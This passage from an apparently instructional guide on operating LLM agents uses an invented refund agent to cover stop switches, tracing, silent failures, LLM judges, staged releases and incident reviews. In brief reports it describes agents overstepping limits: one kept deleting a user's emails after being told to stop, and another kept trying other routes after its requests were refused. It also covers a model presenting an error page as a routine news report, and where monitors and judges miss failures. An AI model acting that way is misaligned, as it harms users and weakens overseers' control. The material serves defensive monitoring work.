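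The researchers who ran that test attribute the difference to the kind of task and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. Anthropic's own analysis fits this explanation. In most of the misses it examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up some code, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. Such a gate is likely to work better when the user's permission is clearer.

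These figures suggest that a model can be a better reviewer than a tired person, but they don't justify relying on a model alone. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The refund agent's gate can use fixed rules for nearly everything, because the shop can write down who may receive how much. If the gate used a model and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the 2,000 daily refunds, it would affect eight customers a day, while a 32% error rate would affect about 640.

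### Stopping the agent and handing over

An agent may not obey a message telling it to stop, because the message is only another instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Refusing an agent's individual requests may not work either. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several, and the agent kept trying other ways.

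The shop's stop switch should therefore make the gate refuse every new refund and prevent the harness from starting new runs. It shouldn't switch off everything, because the harness still has to reconcile payments already on their way. Anyone on duty should be able to use the switch, because a false stop usually causes only a delay. Restarting should require a named person who has found out why the agent stopped.

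Most problems need a smaller response than stopping the whole agent. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest stronger responses as the risk becomes more severe, starting with extra logging and moving up to pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system. In the shop, a doubtful refund might wait for confirmation while other runs continue, but payments to several wrong accounts would stop the whole agent.

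A single run also needs a stopping point. Claude Code's auto mode stops after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user what to do. If no user is available, it ends the process. The refund agent can't copy this exactly because the person in the conversation is the customer, who must not approve their own refund, and ending the process would leave them without an answer.

After three refusals, the shop's harness should end the run and put the case in a staff queue, without relying on the model to stop on its own. The case should contain the order, the refund the agent requested, the reason for each refusal, and whether any money has gone out. The harness can take all this from its ledger and the gate's records, then send the customer a fixed message saying that a member of staff will reply.

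## Recording and monitoring agent behaviour

When the invented shop's harness ends a run after three refusals, staff get a case with the order, the request and the reasons. A run that issues a double refund, however, ends with a polite confirmation and produces no case. To find and explain such runs, the shop has to record every run in enough detail to reconstruct it, then check the records for signs of failure.

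### What to record

Pan, Hong and Xie recommend a log that connects each task to the configuration that handled it, the information and tools the agent used, permission checks, human interventions, outside effects and any recovery. For the refund agent, an invented record might include the following:

| What to record | Example | What engineers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Agent 3.2, prompt 41, tool descriptions 17, and the model's name | Whether the failure began with a change |
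| Each call | Refund of £24 on claim 5512-1; no response after ten seconds | Where the run went wrong |
| Permission checks | Refund allowed; order total £24, limit £200 | Whether the gate had the right facts |
| Human interventions | Who approved the refund, when, and what their screen showed | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the mistake |
| Outside effects | One payment of £24 in the payment company's records | What happened to the customer's money |

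The record needs to name both the model the shop requested and the model that replied. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in the services that run language models, describes cases in which a cheaper model replaces the requested one without an error. The substitution is visible in the record only if the provider correctly reports which model replied.

The shop should record successful runs too, because it can't calculate a rate from the 12 double payments without knowing how many timeouts occurred. It can also save the model's stated reasoning, but that reasoning isn't sufficient evidence of what the agent did or why. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

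### Traces and spans

Engineers usually store all this as a trace made up of spans. Each span records one timed step, with a name, a start and end time, some labelled details and a link to the step that started it. The invented trace below shows a refund run in which the payment company's response was lost. It leaves out the order lookup, the policy check and the last model call.

| Span | Started by | Seconds | Details |
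|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | Customer's message | 0.0–18.9 | Agent 3.2, claim 5512-1 |
| `chat model-a` | Agent | 3.8–5.4 | Model requests a £24 refund |
| `execute_tool issue_refund` | Agent | 5.4–16.0 | Refund complete |
| `check_limits` | `issue_refund` | 5.4–5.5 | Allowed |
| `send_refund` | `issue_refund` | 5.5–15.5 | Error: timeout |
| `look_up_payment` | `issue_refund` | 15.5–16.0 | One payment of £24 |
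| `chat model-a` | Agent | 16.0–17.6 | Model requests a message to the customer |
| `execute_tool send_message` | Agent | 17.6–17.8 | Confirmation sent |

An engineer can see from the trace that the harness waited ten seconds, found the payment and didn't send the refund again. In the unrepaired agent, a double refund would appear as a second `send_refund` span. But the trace contains only what the shop's software detected. If the network had delivered the first request twice, the trace would look normal, and only the payment company's records would show two payments. Each trace needs the claim number so that the shop can match it with those records.

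### OpenTelemetry's conventions

The names `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides a common format for monitoring data. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for steps and details that make it easier to use the same records in different monitoring products. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers a whole agent run, with fields for the agent's version, the conversation, the requested and responding models, and the number of tokens. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers individual model calls and names each one after its operation and model. The listed operations don't include permission checks or human approvals, so the shop has to define its own spans for those.

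The conventions are still changing. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, recommends them for trial use but also cautions that they are still changing.

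Renaming a field can disable alarms that search for it. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, for example, renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` (Greptime, 2026). An alarm that still searched for the old field would find no matching records and stay silent, as if there were no failures. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing recording software to keep the old names by default until users choose the new ones. A team should pin the version it uses and test every alarm with a sample failure before upgrading.

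OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding these records to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. It describes a test in which a team of agents does much of this work and engineers review it. The shop has only four tools, so it could probably add the spans by hand.

### Why the usual measures miss silent failures

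Monitoring systems usually track how many runs finish, how long they take and how many produce errors. In the unrepaired refund agent, 300 responses are lost each month, and 12 of those runs end in a double payment. All 12 finish, so the double payments don't change the completion rate. The ten timeouts a day affect only 0.5% of runs, so they may not affect the 99th percentile of response time, the time within which 99% of runs finish. The error rate includes the timeouts, but it stays at 0.5% however many of them lead to a double payment.

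*FailureAtlas* calls such failures silent because the service returns the normal success code and passes every standard health check. In Iannillo and colleagues' MCP-Injector experiment, most runs completed even though task scores fell sharply. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes standard measures of call duration and token use. These help control costs and find slow calls, but they wouldn't reveal a double refund.

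*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a live personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where the agent expected news. The model turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the user as a routine report.

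A person reading the system's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while its 4,286 unit tests caught almost none. The tests' result is partly due to Wu's selection of incidents, which included only failures during which every automated indicator looked normal and so left out any that the tests caught immediately. Wu also owned the system, classified the incidents without independent reviewers and drafted the paper with Claude. The study is better evidence of how long such failures can last than of how often tests miss them.

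### Turning findings into signals

The stress tests have already given the shop a list of failures to look for. Detecting each one needs a rule that compares two records, because an agent's own account of a run usually looks fine even when the run failed.

| Finding | Rule that raises an alarm | When the rule can run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double refund | Two payments for one claim, or a payment that doesn't match the ledger | When the payment company's records arrive, perhaps the next morning | A refund plus store credit |
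| Invented order status | A message states a status, but the trace has no successful order lookup | Before the message goes out | A status that contradicts a successful lookup |
| Retry loop | A run makes more than three refund calls or reaches its limit of 12 tool calls | During the run | Repeated attempts spread over several runs |

Fixed rules like these take little computing power, and staff can easily check why one raised an alarm. The double-refund rule can only run after reconciliation, which is a reason to keep the controls that act before the money goes out.

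Engineers can also use fault injection to find out which failures leave no signal at all. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026), a study of software written by language models, measures this with the fault signals rate (FSR):

FSR = N_signal / N_fault

N_fault is the number of injected faults, and N_signal is the number that left at least one matching sign in the logs. Suppose the shop injects five kinds of fault 40 times each. Explicit errors, delays, lost responses and missing prices always leave a sign, but a believable wrong price never does. The FSR is then N_signal/N_fault = 160/200, or 80%. Recording more of the same data wouldn't improve it, but if the gate compared each refund with the original card payment, it would block the £42 refund for a £24 kettle and log the reason, raising the FSR to 100%.

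A log entry helps only if someone acts on it. In one of Wu's incidents, a component could no longer find a file and ran without its filters for five days. It had logged the problem, but nobody read the entry.

### Detecting gradual change

Some problems show up only as a change across many runs. Pan, Hong and Xie list longer runs and a sudden rise in tool errors as signs of a tool failure. Suppose 5% of the refund agent's runs, or 100 a day, normally need more than four tool calls, and this rises to 110 after the model provider makes an update.

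The daily count has a standard deviation of about ten, so a single day with 110 isn't unusual. An alarm set at 130 would go off by mistake roughly once every two years, but it would take about a month on average to detect this change.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) is faster because it adds up small differences. Each day, the software subtracts 105 (halfway between the old and new levels) from the count and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. An alarm set at a total of 46 would have a similar rate of false alarms but detect the change in about ten days. These figures assume that one day's count doesn't affect the next, so the shop should first adjust for weekends, sales and other regular patterns.

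A statistical alarm shows that something changed, but the change may be harmless, such as an increase in returned Christmas presents. To check for this, engineers can compare the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of incoming messages over time. A shift suggests that customers are asking for different things. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a panel discussion, includes this kind of drift among the operational problems of live agents.

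The shop can also run the same test requests every day. If the results get worse while the requests stay the same, the cause must be in the agent or its tools.

Change detection has two important gaps. A fault present since launch is part of the normal level, so it causes no change. Rare failures have little effect on a daily count, so twelve double payments a month are much easier to find with the payment rule.

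### Language models as judges

Neither a fixed rule nor a daily count will reliably catch an agent that misstates the returns policy in a fluent reply. For this the shop could use an LLM judge, a language model that reads each reply alongside the policy and flags apparent mistakes. The number of alerts it produces per day is:

alerts = N × [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

N is the number of replies, b is the share that are wrong, s is the share of wrong replies the judge flags, and f is the share of correct replies it flags.

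Suppose 1% of the agent's 2,000 daily replies misstate the policy, and the judge flags 90% of those and 2% of the correct ones. It will flag 18 of the 20 wrong replies and about 40 of the 1,980 correct ones. Most of the roughly 58 alerts staff get each day will be false, as in the earlier example of a judge grading refunds, because correct replies far outnumber wrong ones.

| Replies that are wrong | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share that are real |
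|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 58 | 18 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 28 | 18 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 42 | 1.8 | 4% |

Improving the agent therefore makes its alerts less useful. If the shop cuts wrong replies from 1% to 0.1%, staff will still get 42 alerts a day, but 40 of them will be false. They may start dismissing alerts without reading them, as people did with permission requests. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes the same problem in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of those working in security operations centres report burnout.

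Even so, using the judge is much better than reading replies at random. Staff who read 58 random replies a day would find a wrong one about every other day, compared with 18 a day using the judge.

### How many alerts staff can handle

At five minutes each, 58 alerts take nearly five hours a day to review. If the shop can spare only two hours, it can read just 24 replies. Choosing them by the severity of the possible harm is better than taking alerts in the order they arrive.

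In this invented example, 16 of the 58 alerts concern replies that promise or refuse money. Staff read all 16 the same day. They also read four of the other 42, chosen at random, to estimate how many of the less serious alerts are real. They use the last four review slots for randomly chosen replies that the judge passed.

Four replies a day are far too few to measure how often the judge misses mistakes. It misses about two a day among the 1,942 replies it passes, so the sample would include one roughly every eight months. To measure misses, staff could write 100 replies with known mistakes and run the judge on them. If it caught 90, its true detection rate for mistakes of that kind would probably be between 83% and 94%. The random sample is still useful because people reading it may notice problems that the judge's instructions don't cover.

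If staff can't keep up with the serious alerts, the shop has to add reviewers, improve the judge or give the agent less to do. Raising the judge's threshold also reduces the number of alerts, but the judge then usually misses more mistakes.

A simple first check can reduce how often the judge has to run. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for its constitutional classifiers, which detect policy violations in model outputs, from 23% to about 1%. A lightweight check runs on all traffic, and a more intensive analysis runs only on the small share it flags. The shop could similarly send the judge only the replies that mention policy, but any mistakes the first check missed would then never reach the judge.

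Pan, Hong and Xie suggest judging the whole monitoring system by the severe actions it misses, its false alarms, the time it takes to detect and contain a failure, and the share of unsafe actions it stops before they take effect. Speed matters while the agent is still acting. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

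### How accurate judges have been

The 90% and 2% in the example are assumptions. Measured error rates vary widely with the test, as they did for the model that reviews actions in Claude Code. Some measurements also cover only one kind of error. Cao and colleagues found that most of the flags GPT-5 raised as a judge were right, but their check did not show how many breaches it had missed.

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to automate the human reading that had caught most failures in the personal assistant. The monitor has two stages. Five fixed rules, each based on a past incident, check for signs such as error codes in a report for the user. If a rule matches, an LLM judge reads the report and must support any accusation with an exact quotation. The software rejects the accusation if it can't find the quotation.

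In tests on saved examples, the rules caught all six known failure patterns and raised no false alarms on four harmless examples, but they missed all four examples of new patterns. These samples are very small, and zero false alarms in four harmless examples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 53%. The judge normally reads only reports that a rule has flagged, so it has little chance to catch a new pattern, and Wu leaves open whether it could do so.

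Wu then ran the monitor live for 12 days with its alarms switched on, and it raised none. Before seeing the data, Wu had committed to reporting precision as undefined if there were no alarms to check. A period without alarms can mean that the agent worked, or that the monitor missed something or wasn't running.

During development, the monitor itself produced ten silent failures. For a time, its live mode did nothing. In another case, the judge reported that a document was cut short, but the monitor had removed the middle to save space. Requiring the judge to quote exact text is a sensible protection against invented evidence, but it also makes the judge miss failures of omission.

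Of the 24 past incidents Wu labelled, only three were fully visible in the content the monitor read, and another five were partly visible. The other 16, such as a process that failed silently, left nothing for a judge to read. A judge monitoring the refund agent's messages would have the same limitation and would approve a polite message about a £24 refund even if the customer had received £48.

Srikumar and Nguyen defend monitoring against the objection that companies should instead restrict agents through permissions and isolation. They argue that restrictions work only for failures somebody predicted, and that monitoring exists to catch the rest. People who monitor agents can catch unpredicted failures, but Wu's rules caught only the patterns Wu had written them for. The shop can have software check for known failures every day, and staff can use the time saved to read random runs.

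### Finding the cause from a trace

An alarm rarely identifies the cause of a fault. Pan, Hong and Xie conclude that traces can support rapid rollback to an earlier version, but that it remains difficult to use them to find a fault's type and location. Diagnostic accuracy was low in *When Agentic Executions Fail* and for truncated replies in the AgentChaos tests, which supports their conclusion about the difficulty of diagnosis.

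Better records seem to help, since HarnessFix was much more accurate when it could connect each step to the code or prompt behind it. This is a good reason to include versions and links in every trace. These results come from different systems and faults, so they don't show how well an engineer would do with the refund agent, which has only four tools.

The shop's first response to an alarm therefore shouldn't depend on a diagnosis. If double payments appear after an update, staff can stop new refunds before anyone knows whether the prompt, the model or the payment company caused the problem.

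### Alerts based on the error budget

The shop also needs to know when ordinary failures, such as late replies, have become frequent enough to interrupt someone. Site reliability engineers use the burn rate, which measures how fast a service is using its error budget:

burn rate = observed failure rate / allowed failure rate

The shop's 97% target allows 3% of requests to fail. At a burn rate of 1, the budget of 1,800 failures lasts exactly the 30-day month. At a burn rate of 6, it lasts five days. The shop might use these invented limits:

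| Period | Failure rate | Burn rate | Share of monthly budget used in that period | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 45% | 15 | About 2% | Wake the engineer on duty |
| Six hours | 18% | 6 | 5% | An engineer investigates the same day |
| Three days | 6% | 2 | 20% | The team schedules a repair |

The alert over the short period detects an outage quickly, while the one over the long period detects a steady problem that never looks urgent. When traffic is low at night, one failure in two requests would be a 50% failure rate, so the one-hour alert should also require a minimum number of failures, such as ten.

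Wrong payments are too rare for this method. The error budget allows six a month, or one every five days. If they occurred independently at exactly that rate, two would fall on the same day about once every two months. The shop could therefore open a case for each wrong payment and wake an engineer only when a second occurs on the same day, with few needless calls.

A burn rate includes only the failures the shop detected. If staff read a random 1% of replies, each mistake they find should count as about 100 in the estimate. Otherwise, a shop that checks less would appear to have a more reliable agent.

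### Cost, privacy and records held by other companies

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call can become impractically expensive. Their example is a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. The cost depends heavily on how long the runs are, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step.

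The refund agent makes five model calls per run. If each call has about 4,000 tokens of input, a full record of a run takes up roughly 80 kilobytes, or about 5 gigabytes a month for all runs, which is cheap to store. But if a bank's agent makes 50 model calls per run, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, saving the full input every time means storing about 1.3 million tokens per run. Saving only the new text at each step would take 50,000 tokens, about 25 times less, and engineers could still rebuild every input.

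Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring riskier agents in more detail, instead of basing the level of detail on the engineering budget. Cybersecurity teams reduce costs by sampling, for example recording one network packet in 1,000, but random sampling works badly for rare failures. If the shop kept 1% of its traces, it would probably lose all 12 of a month's double refunds. The shop should keep a short record of every action, and the full text only for a random sample and for runs with a timeout, a refusal or an alarm. The software has to choose which full texts to keep after each run ends, because no one can tell at the start which runs will go wrong.

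Recording full text also creates a privacy risk. A customer who writes about a broken kettle may include an address or mention an illness. OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts and replies optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. Wang advises companies to decide, before they turn recording on, what they will remove, where the data may go, how long they will keep it and who can read it. If another company provides the LLM judge, that company also receives the customers' messages.

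Deleting records early protects customers but can destroy evidence. The longest silent failure in Wu's study lasted 60 days, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the records of how the failure began. The shop could keep customers' messages for 30 days, or longer in an open case, and keep claim numbers, amounts and versions for a year. After deleting the messages, it could still find old double refunds but could not read what the agent told the customer.

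Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the data on an agent's actions is spread across companies that don't share it. In the refund agent's case, the model provider knows which model replied, the payment company knows where the money went, and the shop has the trace. A common format would help. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP include a way to pass a trace's identifier to an outside tool, so that both companies can label their records with it. The payment company still has to agree to share its records, so the shop should arrange to receive a daily copy, labelled with the shop's claim numbers, before it lets the agent issue refunds.

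## Testing the safeguards, releasing the agent and learning from incidents

The invented shop's refund agent now has an action ledger, a gate with spending caps, and alarms that compare its records with the payment company's. Any of these can fail, and some rarely run. The harness looks up a payment about ten times a day, so staff would soon notice if the lookups stopped. But the gate's hourly cap should trip by accident only about once in seven years. If somebody disabled it by mistake, the shop might not find out until the agent went out of control, so engineers have to trip the cap on purpose to check that it works.

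### Testing a safeguard from fault to recovery

To test a safeguard, engineers inject the fault it is meant to handle. They check that the safeguard triggers and that its alarm reaches a person, measure how long each takes, and confirm that normal service returns. AWS's Agentic AI Lens, its guidance on building agents, includes the expected fallback in the written pass criteria for each test. Without those criteria, the experiment can't serve as a regression test. AWS also recommends blocking a release if one of these tests fails.

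The shop's gate stops refunds after 300 in an hour or £12,000 in an hour. Engineers could test it by sending a fast stream of requests, with a simulated payment service behind the gate. If every refund were £40, both caps would take effect after the 300th refund, so one could be broken without anyone noticing. The engineers therefore need two tests. Refunds of £200 should trip the money cap after 60 payments, and refunds of £10 should trip the other cap after 300. An invented result of the first test might look like this:

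| Check | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gate stops refunds | After 60 payments | 60 payments |
| The alarm reaches the engineer on duty | Within 5 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Staff can list the payments that went out | All 60 | All 60 |
| Refunds resume after a named person approves | Within an hour of the alarm reaching the engineer | 45 minutes |
| Customers whose requests had to wait get one refund each | No duplicates and none missing | Pass |

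The cap worked, but the test failed because the alarm first went to someone who had changed teams. A test of the gate alone would have passed. AWS lists testing components only in isolation as a common mistake.

One safeguard can also hide a fault in another. If the payment lookup stopped working, the idempotency key would still prevent a second payment, and an end-state check would pass. To test the lookup, engineers have to make the simulated payment company ignore idempotency keys, or check in the trace that the lookup ran. They should also replay the busiest hour of an ordinary day to confirm that the caps don't trip when nothing is wrong.

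AWS recommends quarterly game days, on which the operations team deliberately causes failures in an environment much like the live one. This tests the alarms, the written incident procedures and how staff work under time pressure. At the shop, one engineer could make the simulated payment service fail without telling colleagues which fault to expect. The team might discover that nobody on the evening shift has permission to use the stop switch.

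AWS gives no evidence that monthly experiments and quarterly game days are frequent enough, and it sells the fault-injection service it recommends. A team that rarely changes its agent could reasonably run fewer experiments, but it should keep testing whether alarms reach the right person, because its staff will still change.

### How well tests cover the harness

Most of these safeguards are ordinary code in the harness or the gate, which engineers can test without running a model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well developers do this in ten popular open-source agents, including OpenHands, Aider and OpenClaw. It focused on harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool request and decides whether to carry it out.

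They used two kinds of measure. Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision. Suppose the refund agent has a rule blocking any refund that would take the total refunded on an order above £200. A test of a £24 refund runs the line containing the rule but covers only one of its two branches. Adding a test of a £350 refund covers both.

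A mutation score measures how well the tests detect mistakes in the code. A tool makes many small changes to the code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. If a test that passed on the original code fails on a mutant, the test has "killed" it, and the score is the share of mutants killed. In the example, a mutant that changes "above £200" to "£200 or above" would survive both tests despite full coverage, because only a test with a total of exactly £200 would kill it.

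On average, the existing tests covered 44% of lines and 41% of branches in the code that handles model output, and the mutation score was 33.6%. The tests ran the code containing about 26% of the mutants but failed to detect them. Mutation scores ranged from 3.6% for RD-Agent to 70.9% for Kimi Code.

Xiong and colleagues argue that this code gets too little attention given how much depends on it. The figures only partly support this, since the code's average line coverage was lower than that of whole projects (44% against 49%) but its branch coverage was slightly higher (41% against 37%). The projects seem to test most of their code lightly.

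Tests covered every outcome at 26% of the 700 sampled decision points and no outcome at 50%. Coverage was lower for error recovery, where only nine of the 51 decision points (18%) had every outcome tested. That sample is small, but gaps there are more worrying because Yuan and colleagues traced most catastrophic failures in conventional systems to the same kind of code. Rules that enforce a policy were better covered, with every outcome tested for 15 of 30.

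Kimi Code's developers built reusable testing tools, including fake models that return correctly structured replies and local servers that imitate outside services. The shop could similarly build a small library of fake refund requests, such as one with a missing amount and one for exactly £200.

Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write such tests. It found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. One bug was in a Browser Use safeguard that removes secrets from the agent's saved history but missed any secret in a list inside another list. HarnessTester found only 43 of a separate set of 250 old bugs, even though the researchers had specified which part of the code to test.

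All ten projects are open source, so companies' private agents may have better or worse tests. Even perfect scores would measure only how well the tests cover the code around the model, so the shop still needs repeated runs to find out what the model does after a timeout.

### Releasing a new version in stages

Once a new version passes its tests, the shop can release it gradually. In shadow running, the new version receives copies of live requests while the old one keeps serving customers. The new version can look up real orders, but its refunds and messages go to simulated tools. Staff compare the two versions' decisions and read the cases where they differ.

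OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar method using past traffic. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour before release and compared them with what happened afterwards. Across several GPT-5 models, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were much larger.

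OpenAI also tried this on 120,000 of its employees' runs with coding agents. Running the new model with real tools would have been dangerous and hard to reproduce, so a second language model simulated the tools' responses. When that second model had access to the original run, the code and examples of earlier tool calls, a program could tell simulated runs from real ones only about as well as chance.

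The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still uses targeted tests for rare, severe failures. If engineers replayed a month of the shop's requests, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 requests would appear about six times on average. But replays and shadow runs use simulated payments, so they include lost responses only if engineers inject them. Replays also lack customers' answers to any question that only the new version asks.

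The next stage is a canary release, in which the new version serves a small share of real customers. With 5% of traffic, the refund agent would handle 100 requests a day, or 700 a week, which is enough to find common problems. If the failure rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the shop would expect 42 failures in a week instead of 21, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A single day's results are much weaker evidence, because even at the 3% rate, six or more failures would occur by chance on about one day in 12.

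It isn't enough for rare faults. If 0.5% of calls lose their response, the week will contain about 3.5 lost responses. If the new version pays twice after 4% of them, the chance of seeing at least one double payment is:

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.04)^700 ≈ 13%

A one-week canary would therefore miss the fault about 87% of the time. The canary would have to run for about 150 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Fault injection gives the same chance with 74 test runs, so the shop should treat a clean canary week as evidence about everyday service and use fault injection to test for lost responses.

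The shop should choose the 5% at random by customer, so that each person stays on one version, and compare them with customers on the old version in the same week. The canary also needs its own hourly refund cap. It should make about ten refunds in its busiest hour, so a cap of 25 would limit a runaway agent far better than the full agent's cap of 300.

### Rolling back

If the canary release goes wrong, the shop returns to the old version. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends keeping a full history of prompts, tool permissions and the limits on the agent's decisions, so a team can restore an earlier version within minutes. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends automatic rollback when quality falls below a set threshold. AWS also advises teams to practice rolling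 back before they need to.

That test should include unfinished refunds, because a rollback restores the software but doesn't undo payments. Suppose the new version uses a different format for its idempotency keys. It sends a refund request, the response gets lost, and the shop rolls back. The old version finds the open refund and retries it with a key in the old format, so the payment company treats it as a new request and pays twice. Engineers can prevent this by having both versions reuse the key saved in the ledger. They should then test the fix by rolling back while several simulated refunds are waiting for a response.

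Wrong payments are too rare for a threshold based on the failure rate, so the shop could pause the canary after any confirmed wrong payment and have an engineer decide whether to roll back.

### Changes that make old evidence expire

As Pan, Hong and Xie recommend, the shop should retest the affected parts after each change. The table shows how this applies to the refund agent.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to rerun |
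|---|---|---|
| Model | Any result that depends on the model's choices | 74 dropped-response runs, the permanent-outage test, the reworded requests and the ordinary refund tests; 299 dropped-response runs to claim a rate below 1% again |
| Prompt | The same results, even after a one-line edit | The same tests |
| Tool or its description | How the agent and harness interpret that tool's responses | Scripted tests of the harness, and every fault test that uses the tool |
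| Data, such as the returns policy or the mix of requests | The correct answers and the estimate of live performance | The representative set, after staff update its answers and proportions |
| Harness, gate or alarm | Whether the safeguard works | Scripted tests, and the whole test from fault to recovery |
| Staff rota | Whether anybody responds | A test alarm |

Even a one-line edit to a prompt can justify repeating all those runs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case. On 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the coding agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. When users complained, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the instruction four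 days after its release.

Two earlier changes had also made the agent worse. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, a trade-off that users disliked. The other was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but a bug caused the deletion to repeat at every later turn. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic now evaluates every change to the prompt on each model and has more of its staff use the same version as customers.

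Small drops take many runs to detect. The shop would need about 750 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 97% to 94%. It could reserve tests of that size for a new model or a major prompt change, and otherwise rely on the smaller tests and a canary release.

AWS recommends recording release times alongside quality measurements, so that engineers can connect a drop in quality to a particular version. Some changes happen without the shop's knowledge, such as an update to the payment service. If quality falls when the shop has changed nothing, the engineers should check the outside services first.

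### Reviewing an incident

Some failures will still reach customers. In a blameless review of such a failure, the team assumes the people involved acted sensibly given what they knew, and asks what made the mistake easy to make and hard to notice. The main reason to avoid blame is that people who expect punishment may leave out details that others need to prevent a repeat.

Suppose an engineer raises the refund cap for a sale and forgets to lower it. In a blameless review, the team would ask why the gate accepted a higher cap with no end date, whereas a review that blamed the engineer might end with a reminder to be careful. The team could then make every temporary cap expire and add a test that passes only if the gate rejects a higher cap with no end date.

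Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives a detailed public account of faults in the systems that run Claude models. Such faults could have made a company's agent worse even if the company had changed nothing. On 5 August 2025, a routing bug began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was distributed made the first bug much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

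Users had begun complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and began investigating only late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. Rollout to all platforms took another two weeks.

The postmortem explains why the company's checks failed, even though engineers normally release changes to a small group first. The evaluations were noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The postmortem doesn't name anyone as responsible for the changes.

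The average also didn't show that some users were affected more than others. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too, and about 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one misrouted message. The shop should count affected customers as well as failed requests.

A safeguard had hidden one of the other bugs. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a problem in which the system sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug. Before removing a safeguard, a team should therefore inject the faults it might be hiding and check that the system copes without it.

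Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and a plan to run them continuously on live systems. It also added a release test for unexpected characters, because one bug had inserted Thai or Chinese text into English replies.

### From an incident to a new test

On AWS's scale of operational maturity, a company at the highest level automatically generates test scenarios from live incidents. Software can copy the request and the tool responses from a trace, but a person still has to decide what the correct final state would have been. As with any regression test, engineers should run each new test on the unrepaired version first.

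OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this process for a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed, and the company paused access. OpenAI then built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would not approve. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user.

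OpenAI then replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious breach over the next several weeks.

The order is a good model for other companies. The evidence that the safeguards work is weaker, because OpenAI published no counts from the replays and assessed the severity itself. OpenAI also notes that the model might not repeat the same action in a replay, so a clean result could be luck unless engineers replay each case many times. The new evaluations are based on known incidents, so they may not reveal different kinds.

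### Measuring whether repairs help

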